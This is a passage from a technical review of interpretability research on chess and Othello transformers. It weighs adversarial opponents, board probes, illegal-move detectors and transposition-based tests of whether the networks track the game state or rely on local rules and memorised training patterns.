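They explain the earlier robustness by the network's tendency to return to familiar games. A network trained on good games gives most of its probability to a few strong moves, so its replies tend to bring the game back to positions like those in its training set, where it predicts well, even when its opponent tries to prevent this. A network trained on random games has no such preference. Its replies don't tend to bring the game back, so the opponent has more chances to reach a position where the network fails. Random openings make the Lichess network less robust because the game is already far from familiar positions when the attack begins.

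The results for the opponent that plays the network's own top legal moves support this. Starting with 20 or 40 random moves didn't help it, and starting with 60 raised its success rate to 35.1 per cent, from 28.7 per cent after a familiar opening. When both sides play the network's top moves, the game seems to drift back towards familiar play even after a strange start. But familiar play doesn't prevent errors. When the network played both sides after a familiar opening, it broke a rule in 42.7 per cent of games, probably often by predicting an early end.

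Part of the Lichess network's robustness may simply come from winning quickly, since a shorter game requires fewer predictions and so gives it fewer chances to break a rule. Its games against the random opponent lasted an average of about 50 moves after the opening, compared with about 107 for the network trained on 10 million synthetic games. Most of the Lichess network's games ended without an error, presumably because it checkmated its opponent.

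The random openings are also longer than the familiar ones, which had only 10 moves, so some of the rise may come from starting later in the game. Comparing the three random conditions has the same problem, because adding random moves makes the position both stranger and later in the game.

The other two views can also explain why errors increase in strange positions. Pieces on unusual squares may be harder to track, which would produce more wrong boards, and local rules for rare patterns get little training. The training-games view adds a reason why curated and synthetic networks should differ, and it correctly predicts which of them depends on a familiar opening.

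### A network that is given the board

A model that is given the current position does not have to track pieces, so the effect of unfamiliar positions can be tested separately. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, used a transformer with about 270 million parameters that receives the position as text. They trained it on about 528 million positions from Lichess games, each paired with the move that Stockfish rated best. The data does not directly distinguish bad legal moves from illegal ones.

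The researchers removed all positions that only a pawn promotion can produce, such as those with three white queens, then tested the network on such positions and other unusual boards. They did not restrict its output to legal moves.

| Test positions | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| Familiar positions and puzzles | 100% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or two bishops on one colour | 99.6% |
| Game positions with two bishops on one colour | 97.6% |
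| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96.45–97.0% |
| Boards with up to 4 rooks and 15 knights for White | 90.2% |

These results count against a strong form of the training-games view. The network learned only from best moves, but it chose a legal move at least 96 per cent of the time on most kinds of board that its training data excluded. Mészáros and colleagues also found that it learned early in training to move only its own pieces, which is a rule rather than a strategy. Its knowledge of the rules also extended further than its strategy. On the boards full of knights, it matched Stockfish's first choice only 2 per cent of the time, against 56.3 per cent on familiar positions, but nine in ten of its moves were still legal.

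They also support a weaker form of the view. This network does not have to work out the board from earlier moves, yet it breaks the rules more often the further a position lies from its training data, so unfamiliar positions can cause illegal moves without any error in tracking the pieces. The perfect score on familiar positions comes from 2,000 boards, too few to rule out an illegal-move rate below about 0.15 per cent, which is roughly the rate of the Lichess network that has to track the board.

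### Games longer than those in training

Balogh and Jelasity excluded games of more than 150 moves from all their training sets, counting each player's moves separately. Many of their networks suddenly became extremely unreliable when attacks ran past that length. The effect was strongest in networks trained on large sets of games to give every legal continuation equal probability.

This helps explain why the attack that maximises total illegal probability worked so well against the equal-probability Lichess network, even though that network had the lowest illegal-move rate on ordinary games, 0.02 per cent. The attack succeeded in 95.1 per cent of games, about twice as often as against the ordinary Lichess network. The equal-probability network has learned to treat all legal moves alike, so it doesn't favour winning moves and its games are long. Against a random opponent they lasted an average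 of about 132 moves after the opening, so many would have run past move 150.

Game length may also explain why the synthetic networks did so badly against weak opponents. The random opponent beat the network trained on 10 million synthetic games in 67.3 per cent of games. Illegal moves account for 9.3 percentage points of this and wrong endings for 16.4. The other losses presumably came from output that wasn't a properly written move, and many of them may have come after move 150.

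Balogh and Jelasity read the sudden failure as a sign that the networks don't use an abstract board that is independent of game length. The rules of chess don't change at move 151, so a network that relied only on the board and the rules should work as well after that move as before it. A network that has learned what its training games look like has no basis for predictions in games longer than those.

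The errors may instead come from the design of the networks. They are based on GPT-2, which adds a learned list of numbers to its activations for each position in the sequence. Positions beyond the longest training game never occur in training, so their numbers stay close to their random starting values. Adding these numbers could corrupt a network's activations regardless of what it had learned about the board.

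To check whether their findings depend on the design, Balogh and Jelasity trained another 24 networks of the same size based on LLaMA, a newer design that encodes each move's place in the sequence by rotating the activations instead of using a learned list. These networks were less sound overall and made most of their errors before move 150. Some could still predict legal moves beyond it, especially those trained to give legal continuations equal probability. The researchers suspect the different encoding is the reason. However, the LLaMA networks still showed a substantial bias towards the 150-move limit, so the encoding can't be the whole explanation.

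## Whether illegal moves come from wrong boards

All three readings allow for both wrong boards and illegal moves, but they differ on how the two are connected. On the misrepresentation reading, the network applies the rules correctly to a wrong board, so its illegal move should be legal on the board it represents. On the other two readings, the network can predict an illegal move even when its board is right. Researchers can test this by sorting positions according to whether the decoded board is right and whether the top prediction is legal.

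| | Top prediction legal | Top prediction illegal |
|---|---|---|
| **Decoded board right** | Fits every reading | Counts against misrepresentation, and fits a misfiring local rule or a position unlike the training games |
| **Decoded board wrong** | Fits every reading if the wrong squares don't affect the legal moves, and otherwise favours local rules | Favours misrepresentation if the move is legal on the decoded board, and otherwise the other two readings |

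The bottom right cell needs a further check, because the error in the board may be unrelated to the illegal move. For example, an Othello network might predict E3, which is illegal because the disc on D3 is black. A decoded board that shows D3 as white would explain this prediction, but a board whose only error is in a far corner would not.

A move can also be illegal because the network encodes the wrong player to move. Probes that label pieces as black or white don't detect this error, so the board they decode can still be correct.

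### Wrong boards with legal moves

Othello models often predict legal moves even when their boards are wrong. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) investigated why by taking a network trained on 1 million games to predict the next move and training it further to output the board. Its boards were often wrong but frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true boards. The same was true of Mamba models, which update a running summary of the sequence instead of looking back over all of it.

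The researchers conclude that such a network often recovers "enough of" the board to work out the legal moves. This makes sense because two different boards can allow the same moves, and next-move training doesn't directly reward the network for telling them apart at that point. The difference may matter later in the game, but a transformer can go back to the move list then.

This result fits the local-rules reading, but it also fits a network that represents the whole board and tracks squares less accurately when they don't matter yet. It is weaker evidence about the original Othello-GPT, which trained on 20 times as many games and from whose activations a linear probe could read over 99 per cent of squares correctly. The further training also changed the network, so the boards show what it could easily learn to output, which may differ from what it represented before.

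### Checking illegal moves against the decoded board in chess

Balogh and Jelasity provide the only direct figures on illegal moves. In their board attack, the opponent always plays the legal move that makes the decoded board as wrong as possible. The table gives the share of the network's illegal replies that were legal on the decoded board.

| Training games | Next-move training | Next-move training with a joint board probe | Equal-probability training | Equal-probability training with a joint board probe |
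|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 500,000 | 38.6% | 36.5% | 47.7% | 46.0% |
| Synthetic, 2 million | 27.9% | 10.7% | 32.8% | 25.9% |
| Synthetic, 10 million | 14.4% | 5.1% | 10.5% | 4.4% |
| Millionbase, 500,000 | 30.5% | 25.8% | 51.4% | 57.5% |
| Stockfish, 8 million | 18.1% | 3.4% | 12.4% | 18.4% |
| Lichess, 16 million | 19.3% | 2.3% | 9.3% | 14.2% |

For the three largest sets of games, 2.3 to 19.3 per cent of the networks' illegal moves were legal on the decoded board. The rest, at least four in five, were illegal on that board too, so a wrong board can't explain them.

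Balogh and Jelasity define these numbers in two opposite ways. In the table's caption, they are the share of illegal moves that are legal on the decoded board, but in the body text they are the share that are also illegal there. Under the body text's definition, the low numbers would mean that wrong boards could explain most of the illegal moves, but Balogh and Jelasity conclude the opposite.

The networks with a joint board probe also support the caption. On ordinary Lichess games, that probe reads at least 99.99 per cent of squares correctly. If the text were right, 97.7 per cent of this network's illegal moves would be legal on the decoded board, which is hard to believe when the probe is so accurate, even under attack.

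By contrast, when networks were trained on only 500,000 games, between a quarter and just over half of their illegal moves were legal on the decoded board. So wrong boards may explain many of the errors of a poorly trained network, and more training may remove those errors first. Part of the difference could be chance, however, because an illegal move is more likely to happen to be legal on a less accurate board. Balogh and Jelasity don't report how often a randomly chosen illegal move would be legal on the same boards, a figure that would separate the two explanations.

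### What counts as an illegal move

The shares also depend on which errors the paper counts as illegal moves, because its attacks also succeed when the network wrongly ends the game. The board attack succeeded in 541 of 1,000 games against the network trained on 10 million synthetic games. In those 541 games, the network made an illegal move in 134 and wrongly ended the game in 382.

If this network's 14.4 per cent is a share of all 541 successes, it represents about 78 moves, or 58 per cent of the 134 actual illegal moves. That would reverse the conclusion for this network.

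The paper's wording suggests that the shares refer to illegal moves only, and so does the pattern across networks. On that reading, the shares fall from 38.6 to 27.9 to 14.4 per cent as the synthetic training set grows, as one would expect when the decoded board becomes more accurate. If they refer to all successes, the corrected shares would be 49, 56 and 58 per cent, rising as the board improves, which is possible but less natural.

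### How well the board attack works

Balogh and Jelasity also treat the attack's weakness as evidence against the idea that wrong boards cause illegal moves. If they did, positions that confuse the board probe should produce many illegal moves. Yet on all three synthetic training sets, the attack beat the ordinary network less often than an opponent playing random legal moves did. They confirmed that the attack makes the decoded board worse, and it worked no better after they retrained the probe to give more weight to squares with pieces.

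But the comparison ignores game length. Against the network trained on 10 million synthetic games, games with the board attack lasted an average of 44 moves after the opening, while games with the random opponent lasted 107, so the random opponent had more than twice as many chances to cause an illegal move. The table shows the number of illegal moves per move played, excluding wrong endings.

| Synthetic training games | Random legal moves | Least probable legal moves | Board attack |
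|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.77 per 100 moves | 1.10 | 1.52 |
| 2 million | 0.32 | 0.72 | 1.09 |
| 10 million | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Measured this way, the board attack produced illegal moves two to three and a half times as fast as random play. It was also faster than the opponent that always plays the move the network considers least likely, though only slightly for the best-trained network. The attack is therefore stronger than its success rate suggests. The rates still don't show that wrong boards cause the illegal moves, because the attack also leads to strange positions, where a network may fail for other reasons.

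The shares of illegal moves are also weaker evidence because these positions are unusual. The attack selects positions where the probe fails, and the network may not make the same mistakes there, so the probe may reflect the network's own board less accurately than it does in ordinary games.

### Gradients at the last layer

Balogh and Jelasity next compared two gradients with respect to the activations after the last layer, one for the loss on the next move and one for the probe's loss on the board. Each gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the activations would increase that loss fastest. If the two tasks relied on the same information, the gradients should overlap.

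Balogh and Jelasity measured the overlap by cosine distance, which is 1 − cos θ for two vectors at angle θ. The distance is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at a right angle. For each of the 24 networks, the average distance over 10,000 games was between 0.966 and 1.000. They conclude that the two tasks use independent parts of the activations.

However, two random directions in a space with many dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. In n dimensions, the typical size of the cosine between them is about √(2/(πn)). Cao and colleagues give 0.035 for the 512 dimensions of Othello-GPT, and the formula gives 0.029 for the 768 dimensions of the chess networks. The largest average overlap in chess, 0.034 for the ordinary Lichess network, is about this size. But random overlaps can be positive or negative and would average almost zero over thousands of games,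 so the chess networks probably have a real but very small overlap.

A network could use its board to choose a move even if the two gradients were exactly at right angles. Suppose it uses its board in the middle layers to compute that the bishop on f1 can move, and then writes "f1" into the directions that the output step reads. If the record of the board stays in other directions, the two gradients would be at right angles even though the board determined the move.

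### Training with a board probe

Training the networks jointly with a board probe gives stronger evidence. In the Lichess network, this made the decoded board almost perfect without lowering the illegal-move rate. The strongest attack on the network trained on 10 million synthetic games succeeded about as often with the probe (97.6 per cent) as without it (97.2 per cent).

Balogh and Jelasity also compared the legal moves with the moves the network accepts, meaning those it gives a probability of at least 1 per cent. They divided the number of moves that were both accepted and legal by the number that were accepted, legal or both. If 30 moves are legal and the network accepts 27 of them and three illegal ones, the score is 27/33, or 0.82. They computed the same score for the moves that are legal on the decoded board. After joint training, those moves matched the truly legal ones almost exactly,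 while the moves the network accepted matched them much less closely.

This gap is unsurprising in networks trained on curated games, because they learn to give little probability to bad legal moves. It is harder to explain in networks trained on synthetic games, because ordinary training on random play rewards giving probability to every legal move.

Joint training had a clear benefit in Balogh and Jelasity's tests when games began with 60 random moves, although they call the benefit negligible. In those games, the random opponent beat the ordinary Lichess network 49.5 per cent of the time and the jointly trained one 34.3 per cent. Joint training also lowered the strongest attack's success rate from 86.4 to 79.7 per cent and the board attack's from 24.5 to 15.4 per cent. After 20 random moves, there was almost no difference between the networks.

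Better tracking seems to help in long and unusual games, where tracking is hardest. With 1,000 games per test, a difference of 15 percentage points is too large to be sampling error. But Balogh and Jelasity trained only one network of each kind, so differences between training runs could explain part of it.

### When the network uses its board

All of these chess results come from a probe on the last layer. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Othello-GPT first updates its board and then predicts moves from it. If chess networks work the same way, they have already used the board by the last layer, and the probe reads what is left of it. A square could then be correct in the last layer even though it was wrong in the middle layers, where the network chose its move.

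Joint training doesn't remove this problem, because it rewards a correct board only at the last layer. The network may therefore compute the board too late to use it in choosing a move.

The chess networks predict each move in two steps, first the start square and then the end square. The probe reads the board once, just after the opponent's move. Before it predicts the end square, the network receives its own start square as input, and no probe reads the board at that point.

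The Othello edits avoid these problems because researchers change the board inside the network and see the predictions change to match. The edits show that a wrong square can produce an illegal move, but not how many illegal moves arise that way, which is what the chess shares concern. A network could use its board for every prediction and still make most of its illegal moves by misapplying the rules to that board. The misrepresentation reading would then be wrong about where most illegal moves come from, even though it describes correctly how the network works.

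### Kinds of illegal chess move

The type of illegal move also gives a clue to its cause. Balogh and Jelasity sorted the rule violations in their attacks into seven types. They consider only two of these, moving a piece from an empty square and moving an opponent's piece, to be clear signs of a wrong board.

Two other types of illegal move were among the most common in every network. One is choosing a piece that can't move, for instance because it is blocked or because the player must first answer a check. The other is a mixed group that includes jumping over pieces and castling when the rules forbid it. Most violations of the rules for moving pieces were king moves in the networks trained on synthetic games and pawn moves in the ordinary networks trained on large curated sets.

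*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* earlier analyzed moves that follow the piece's movement rules but leave the player's own king in check. These errors were common when the king was in check and the network moved another piece, and when the network moved a king that was not in check. In one example, the network had to move a queen whose only legal move was to a square where it could be captured. Strong players would rarely choose such a move, so the network had little reason to learn it, as the training-games reading predicts.

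A move that ignores a check suggests that the network has a problem with the rules but doesn't prove it. If the network has lost track of the rook giving check, the move is legal on the network's internal board.

### Networks that receive the position

Mészáros and colleagues tested a chess transformer that receives the current position, so its illegal moves show how often such a network breaks the rules when it doesn't have to track pieces. On 1,000 puzzles with unusual sets of pieces, it made four illegal moves, each time by moving a pinned piece.

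A pinned piece stands between its own king and an enemy piece that would otherwise attack the king, so moving it is illegal even if the piece normally moves that way. To detect a pin, the network has to check the whole line from the attacker through the piece to the king. It failed in about 1 per cent of the 342 cases with a pinned piece on the board. Leaving the king exposed is the same kind of error as in the earlier analysis, but here the network didn't have to remember where any piece was.

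The network made only legal moves in familiar positions, but when it played whole games of standard chess, 99.92 per cent of its moves were legal. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that pawn promotions explain the illegal moves, because promotions can create positions that the researchers had removed from the training data. Such positions made up 0.29 per cent of those in which the network had to move. In separate tests on positions of this kind, 2.4 to 2.8 per cent of its moves were illegal. At that rate, promotions would make about 0.008 per cent of all its moves illegal, about a tenth of the 0.08 per cent observed. Most of the illegal moves must have another cause, unless the promoted positions in these games were much harder than those in the tests.

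The network that receives the position has an illegal-move rate of 0.08 per cent, about half the 0.15 per cent of the ordinary Lichess network, which has to track the board. This suggests that errors in applying the rules could account for a large part of the ordinary network's illegal moves. The comparison is rough, because the network that receives the position has three times as many parameters, learned from Stockfish's best moves, and played against different opponents. It may also misread the position, which it receives as a line of text.

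### Networks trained to output the position

Walker and Lyons tested networks that track the state of a chess game without having to choose moves. After each move, the network outputs 75 labels. 64 of them give the contents of the squares, and the rest cover the player to move, castling rights, possible en passant captures and two move counters. Walker and Lyons count a state as correct only if all 75 labels are correct.

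The networks were trained on 10 million Lichess games, then tested on new human games and on games of random legal moves. The transformers improved greatly with size.

| Transformer | Parameters | States right, human games | States right, random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 3.1 million | 26.7% | 2.6% |
| 2 layers | 7.8 million | 74.4% | 8.6% |
| 4 layers | 18.1 million | 99.86% | 59.5% |
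| 6 layers | 36.7 million | 99.96% | 72.9% |

On human games, a six-layer transformer can track the state almost perfectly when trained to do so. It gets 0.04 per cent of states wrong, about a quarter of the ordinary Lichess network's illegal-move rate. If a network that predicts moves tracked the state this well and used it, wrong states could explain at most about a quarter of an illegal-move rate that high. Ordinary next-move networks probably track the state less well, since probes on them get about two squares wrong per board, although some of those errors may come from the probe.

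Much of the fall in accuracy on random games comes from their length, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that unfamiliar positions cause tracking errors. The random games averaged 328 moves, counting each player's moves separately, and the human games averaged 69. Walker and Lyons therefore cut the random games to the same lengths as the human ones. On the shortened games, the largest version of each of their four architectures got between 96.6 and 99.0 per cent of states right.

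Some errors in the longer games may not involve the pieces. One counter gives the current move number, which reaches values in the random games that are rare in human play. A wrong counter makes the whole state count as wrong but doesn't change where the pieces can move. On random games, the largest transformer averaged only half a wrong label per state.

Even when games were the same length, unfamiliar ones raised the share of wrong states from at most 0.05 per cent to between 1 and 3.4 per cent for networks of this size. Mészáros and colleagues found that unfamiliar positions also raise the illegal-move rate of a network that doesn't track anything, to between 0.4 and 3.6 per cent on most of their unusual boards. Unfamiliar positions thus harm board tracking and the choice of legal moves by similar amounts. When the Lichess network makes an illegal move after a random opening, either could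 be the cause, and only checking each illegal move against the board can show which.

### Traces of illegal moves in Othello-GPT

Cao and colleagues studied illegal moves in Othello directly, but they inserted the moves themselves. They replaced one move in a legal game with a move that breaks one of Othello's three rules (empty square, capture and turn). They then trained linear probes on the activations after the sixth layer, just after the network received that move.

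They measured the results by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen illegal move gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legal one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the moves, so it needs no cut-off between "legal" and "illegal".

A probe trained to separate legal from illegal moves reached an AUROC of 0.94 and classified 89 per cent of moves correctly. A second probe, which also had to name the violation, was right for 78 per cent of moves, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among the four classes. It did worst on moves to occupied squares, which is surprising because this rule is the simplest of the three. Except for the four centre squares, checking it only requires looking for the square in the move list.

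Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. It starts from how far the activations move between one turn and the next:

d = ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖,

where zₜ is the list of 512 activations at move t. From 1,222 legal games, they computed the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of this distance at each stage of the game, and converted each distance into a score g = −(d − μ)/σ. The score is high when the step is shorter than usual. The detector then compares the average of g over four steps starting at the suspected move with the average over the four steps before.

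Steps tended to be shorter after illegal moves, and the detector reached an AUROC of 0.68. It did best on moves that capture nothing (0.76) and worse on moves to occupied squares (0.60). The steps may be shorter because a move without captures leaves the rest of the board unchanged, so the network has less to update. Cao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

They also applied the detector to features from sparse autoencoders. With the best of eight types of autoencoder, the AUROC rose to 0.75.

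A detector based on these scores would raise too many false alarms to be practical. At the cut-off Cao and colleagues chose for the raw activations, it caught 66 per cent of the illegal moves but also flagged 32 per cent of the legal ones. Othello-GPT gives about 0.13 per cent of its probability to illegal moves at each turn, so in games it generates itself, only about one flagged move in 370 would be illegal.

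The more important limit for explaining where illegal moves come from is that the detector and the probes read the network after it has received the illegal move. The detector also uses the next few moves, which came from the original legal game and may no longer fit the board. An AUROC of 0.94 therefore shows that the network reacts differently to legal and illegal inputs, but not that it marks a move as illegal before predicting it, or that its board was right when it made the prediction. A network with a board model would react to an illegal input, but so might one that had only learned what its training games look like.

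### The missing count for Othello-GPT

No published study appears to have checked whether Othello-GPT's illegal moves are legal on the decoded board. The bottom right cell is therefore still empty for Othello-GPT, the network for which the edits work best and the board probes are most accurate.

Cao and colleagues already have what they need for the count. Their network generated 1,000 games, 115 of which contained an illegal move, and their linear probe decodes 99.37 per cent of squares correctly. To fill the table, they would decode the board just before each illegal move and check whether the move is legal on that board. They report that generating the games and reading the activations took minutes on a single graphics processor. At the same rate, 20,000 games would give about 2,300 illegal moves.

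The count would need a baseline. The probe gets an average of 0.40 squares wrong per board, so at most 40 per cent of boards contain an error. If illegal moves had nothing to do with wrong boards, at most about 40 per cent of them should coincide with wrong boards, and fewer still should be legal on those boards. Illegal moves and board errors may both be more frequent late in the game, so the comparison should use positions from the same stage. For each illegal move, the researchers could pick another illegal square at random and check whether it is legal on the same decoded board. If the misrepresentation reading is right, the network's choice should pass this check far more often than the random square.

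Moves sampled from the network's probabilities also differ from its top predictions. Many of the 115 illegal moves probably had very low probabilities and were sampled by chance, and they may have different causes from the rare cases in which an illegal move ranks first. Garg's 1,000 test games contained 34 such cases among nearly 59,000 positions, so studying a few hundred of them would require about 10,000 games.

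## Whether the model recognises one position reached by different moves

Two orders of moves can lead to the same position, which chess players call a transposition. *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the chess example of d4, d5, c4 and c4, d5, d4. In Othello, "C5, C6, D6" and "D6, C6, C5" leave the same seven discs on the board in the same colours, and White can then play only C4 or E6.

A network that works out the board and predicts from it should make the same predictions after two move lists that reach the same position. Researchers can check this without a probe, so probe errors can't distort the result. If the network relies on local rules about patterns in the move list, the two lists will trigger different rules, and its predictions may differ. If it models its training games, its predictions should match how each list continued in those games. In random games the continuation depends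 only on the board, but in games between strong players the order of the moves may also reveal something about the players.

The network must also distinguish positions reached by the same moves in a different order. "C5, C6, E3, C4" and "C5, C4, E3, C6" contain the same four moves by the same players, but D5 is white after the first list and black after the second. As a result, Black can play D6 but not B3 after the first list, and B3 but not D6 after the second. A network that tracked who had played where but ignored the order would confuse the two positions.

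### Positions as states of a machine

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, built tests for both abilities. They treat a game as a deterministic finite automaton, a machine that is always in one of a finite number of states. Each legal move takes it to exactly one next state, and an illegal move takes it to a dead end. Chawla and colleagues describe Othello similarly, as a starting board, a rule that gives the legal moves on any board, and a rule that turns a board and a move into the next board.

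Two sequences are equivalent if every continuation is either legal after both or illegal after both. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, each group of equivalent sequences leads to its own state in the smallest machine that follows the rules. So for any two different states, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other.

*Lecture Notes on Automata, Languages, and Grammars* (2019) gives the example of strings of the letters a and b in which b may never appear twice in a row. Only a may follow a legal string that ends in b. Either letter may follow any other legal string. A string that contains "bb" can never become legal. A machine that checks these strings needs to store only which of these three cases applies.

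Othello is an easier game than chess for testing whether a model recognises one position reached by different moves, because the board and the player to move determine every legal continuation. In chess, the same arrangement of pieces can come with different rights to castle or capture en passant, and the rules on draws depend on earlier moves. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports that most apparent transpositions in a chess program disappeared once the program compared all of this information.

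### The stacking game

The usual test of a game-playing network checks whether its top prediction is legal. Vafa and colleagues use an invented game to show that passing this test can prove little. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, as in Connect Four, but they continue until every column is full, even if someone gets four in a row. A player may choose any column that isn't full, so the state is just the number of discs in each column.

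Suppose that a network always gives each of the seven columns the same probability. It ignores the moves played so far and knows nothing about the board. If columns hold 1,000 discs, each can contain any number from 0 to 1,000, and the share of positions in which no column is full is

(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 0.993.

The network scores highly because the columns are so tall that any column it picks is legal in more than 99 per cent of positions. With columns of six, as in ordinary Connect Four, the share would be (6/7)⁷, or 34 per cent.

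Longer continuations reveal what the model has failed to track about the board. Suppose that each column has room for 1,000 discs, and that two positions differ only in their third and fourth columns, which contain 10 and 12 discs in the first position and 12 and 10 in the second. The shortest continuation that is legal only in the first position drops 989 discs into the third column. That column would then contain 999 discs in the first position but 1,001 in the second, which is over the limit. A test that looks one move ahead can't tell these positions apart.

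Legal moves are much harder to predict by chance in Othello. An untrained Othello-GPT predicts illegal moves almost every time, so an error rate near zero requires information about the game. Late in the game, however, rules based on a few cues can find legal moves without tracking the whole board, which is a milder version of the same problem.

### Exact and nearly exact prediction

Vafa and colleagues say that a network recovers the rules if, after every legal sequence, it accepts exactly the continuations that the rules allow. They prove that this holds if and only if the network always accepts exactly the legal next moves.

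The proof goes through a continuation one move at a time. A ten-move continuation is legal if its first move is legal, its second is legal after the first, and so on. A network that correctly predicts which next moves are legal after every legal sequence is therefore also right about whether the whole continuation is legal.

The argument fails if the network is almost always right but not always, because its rare errors may all occur where knowing the state matters. In the stacking game, they occur at full columns, the only places where a player needs to know the state. Small errors also add up over a whole game.

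A sound network's top prediction is always legal, but a network that recovers the rules must also accept every other legal move. Balogh and Jelasity, citing earlier theory, note that in general no method can learn from examples alone to generate every legal sequence and no illegal ones, but that learning to generate only legal sequences is possible under reasonable assumptions.

### Boundary recall and boundary precision

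Let A(q) be the set of continuations that the rules allow from position q, and M(s) the set that the network accepts after move list s. A trained network gives every move some probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if the network gives each move in it a probability above a cut-off ε, which they set to 1 per cent.

Take two positions q₁ and q₂, and move lists s₁ and s₂ that lead to them. The true boundary B(q₁, q₂) contains the shortest continuations that are legal from q₁ and illegal from q₂. "Shortest" means that each one is legal from both positions until its last move. The network's boundary Bₘ(s₁, s₂) contains the shortest continuations that the network accepts after s₁ but not after s₂. The two measures are

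boundary recall = |B(q₁, q₂) ∩ (M(s₁) \ M(s₂))| ÷ |B(q₁, q₂)|,

boundary precision = |Bₘ(s₁, s₂) ∩ (A(q₁) \ A(q₂))| ÷ |Bₘ(s₁, s₂)|.

The bars denote the number of members in a set, ∩ is the set of members that two sets share, and M(s₁) \ M(s₂) is the set of members of M(s₁) that are not in M(s₂). Recall is the share of the true differences between two positions that the network reproduces, and precision is the share of the network's differences that are true.

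Let q₁ be the position after "C5, C6, E3, C4" and q₂ the position after "C5, C4, E3, C6". D6 is legal only in q₁, so it belongs to the true boundary. The network's recall rises if it gives D6 a probability of 20 per cent after the first list and almost zero after the second. B5 is legal in both positions, so the network's precision falls if it accepts B5 after the first list and rejects it after the second.

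The compression test uses two move lists that lead to the same position. The same continuations are legal after both, so the network is wrong if it treats any continuation as legal after only one. Its precision is 0 if it makes even one such error and 1 if it makes none. The distinction test uses move lists that lead to different positions and measures both precision and recall.

Researchers need both tests. The network that picks columns at random gives each column a probability of one in seven, far above the 1 per cent threshold, so it accepts every continuation. It passes the compression test perfectly, but its distinction recall is zero. A network that treated every move list as a separate state could do well on the distinction test but fail the compression test.

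### The two versions of Othello-GPT

Vafa and colleagues tested the two networks that Li and colleagues had released, running each test 1,000 times. For the compression test, they simulated 1,000 random games and looked for boards that at least two games had reached. They had the network generate 30 complete continuations from one of two move lists that led to the same board, using only moves to which it gave more than 1 per cent probability. They then checked whether it also gave each of those moves more than 1 per cent after the other list. For the distinction test, they compared different boards from equally long stretches of the simulated games.

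| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| A perfect model of the rules | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The synthetic version's compression score is better than it may look. Each pair of move lists gets roughly 1,500 checks (thirty continuations of about 50 moves), and a single failure reduces the pair's score to zero. If a network's errors are independent, it can fail only about one check in 75,000 and still pass 98 per cent of the time.

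The result is evidence against local rules that make the predictions visibly depend on move order, but it doesn't rule out local rules whose sum is almost always right. The result also fits the training-games reading, because in random games the board alone determines the best prediction.

Nearly all the pairs must come from the opening. Millions of boards are possible after about ten moves, so two of 1,000 random games will almost never share one from then on. The test follows the continuations to the end of the game, but the two histories differ only in their first few moves. The test therefore doesn't show whether the synthetic version would recognise a position reached by two quite different middle games, where the network has more captures to track and its decoded board is less accurate.

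Li and colleagues' illegal-move rates and probe errors had already shown a wide gap between the two versions, although Vafa and colleagues write that the existing tests show them performing similarly. The championship version's decoded board has about six wrong squares on average, yet Cao and colleagues cite it as a case in which legality and decoded boards can look near-perfect while the network is probably memorising statistics of familiar sequences. This version's compression failures could also come from errors in its board, if the network reconstructs a different wrong board from each move order.

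### Forced detours

A network that tracks the state correctly should be able to continue from any legal position. To test this, Vafa and colleagues had the networks play whole games but sometimes replaced a network's move with either a random legal move or the legal move to which the network gave the lowest probability. The table gives the share of games that stayed legal to the end.

| Chance of a replacement at each move | Championship, random move | Championship, least likely move | Synthetic, random move | Synthetic, least likely move |
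|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 66% | 70% | 99% | 98% |
| 10% | 5% | 1% | 97% | 99% |
| 25% | 1% | 1% | 97% | 96% |
| 50% | 1% | 0% | 99% | 97% |

If each move has a 1 per cent chance of being replaced, about 55 per cent of 60-move games contain no replaced moves. If all of those games stayed legal, only about a quarter to a third of the championship version's games with at least one replaced move stayed legal.

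The perfect score without detours is odd, because an illegal-move rate of 5.17 per cent, applied independently to 60 moves, would leave only about 4 per cent of games without an illegal move. That is close to the championship version's score with frequent detours. In the taxi experiment described below, the networks always played their top prediction. If the Othello networks did the same from an empty move list, they played the identical game every time, and the 100 per cent score comes from one familiar game. The collapse after a detour may then reflect the championship version's ordinary error rate on games it hasn't seen.

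The synthetic version's few failures also match its ordinary error rate. Garg's count of its illegal predictions implies that three or four games in 100 contain one, and the standard errors in the detour test imply that each figure is based on about 100 games.

The test was easier for the synthetic version because random legal moves produce the kind of game it trained on. This version also gives all legal moves roughly equal probability, so its least likely move is close to a random choice. For the championship version, both random and least likely moves lead to positions that strong players rarely reach.

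Balogh and Jelasity also attacked chess networks with an opponent that plays the least likely legal move. It usually did about as well as one that plays random legal moves, because, they explain, the network can hardly tell unlikely moves apart. But against the network trained on 10 million synthetic games, it succeeded in 51.6 per cent of games, compared with 67.3 per cent for the random opponent.

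The result changed when the network drew its moves at random from its four most probable ones instead of always playing the top one. The opponent that played the least likely move succeeded in 94.4 per cent of games, and the random opponent in 70.3 per cent. The danger of a detour therefore depends on how the network chooses its replies. Opponents that search directly for illegal replies are stronger still, so surviving detours is far from enough to show that a network is sound.

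### The same tests on taxi routes

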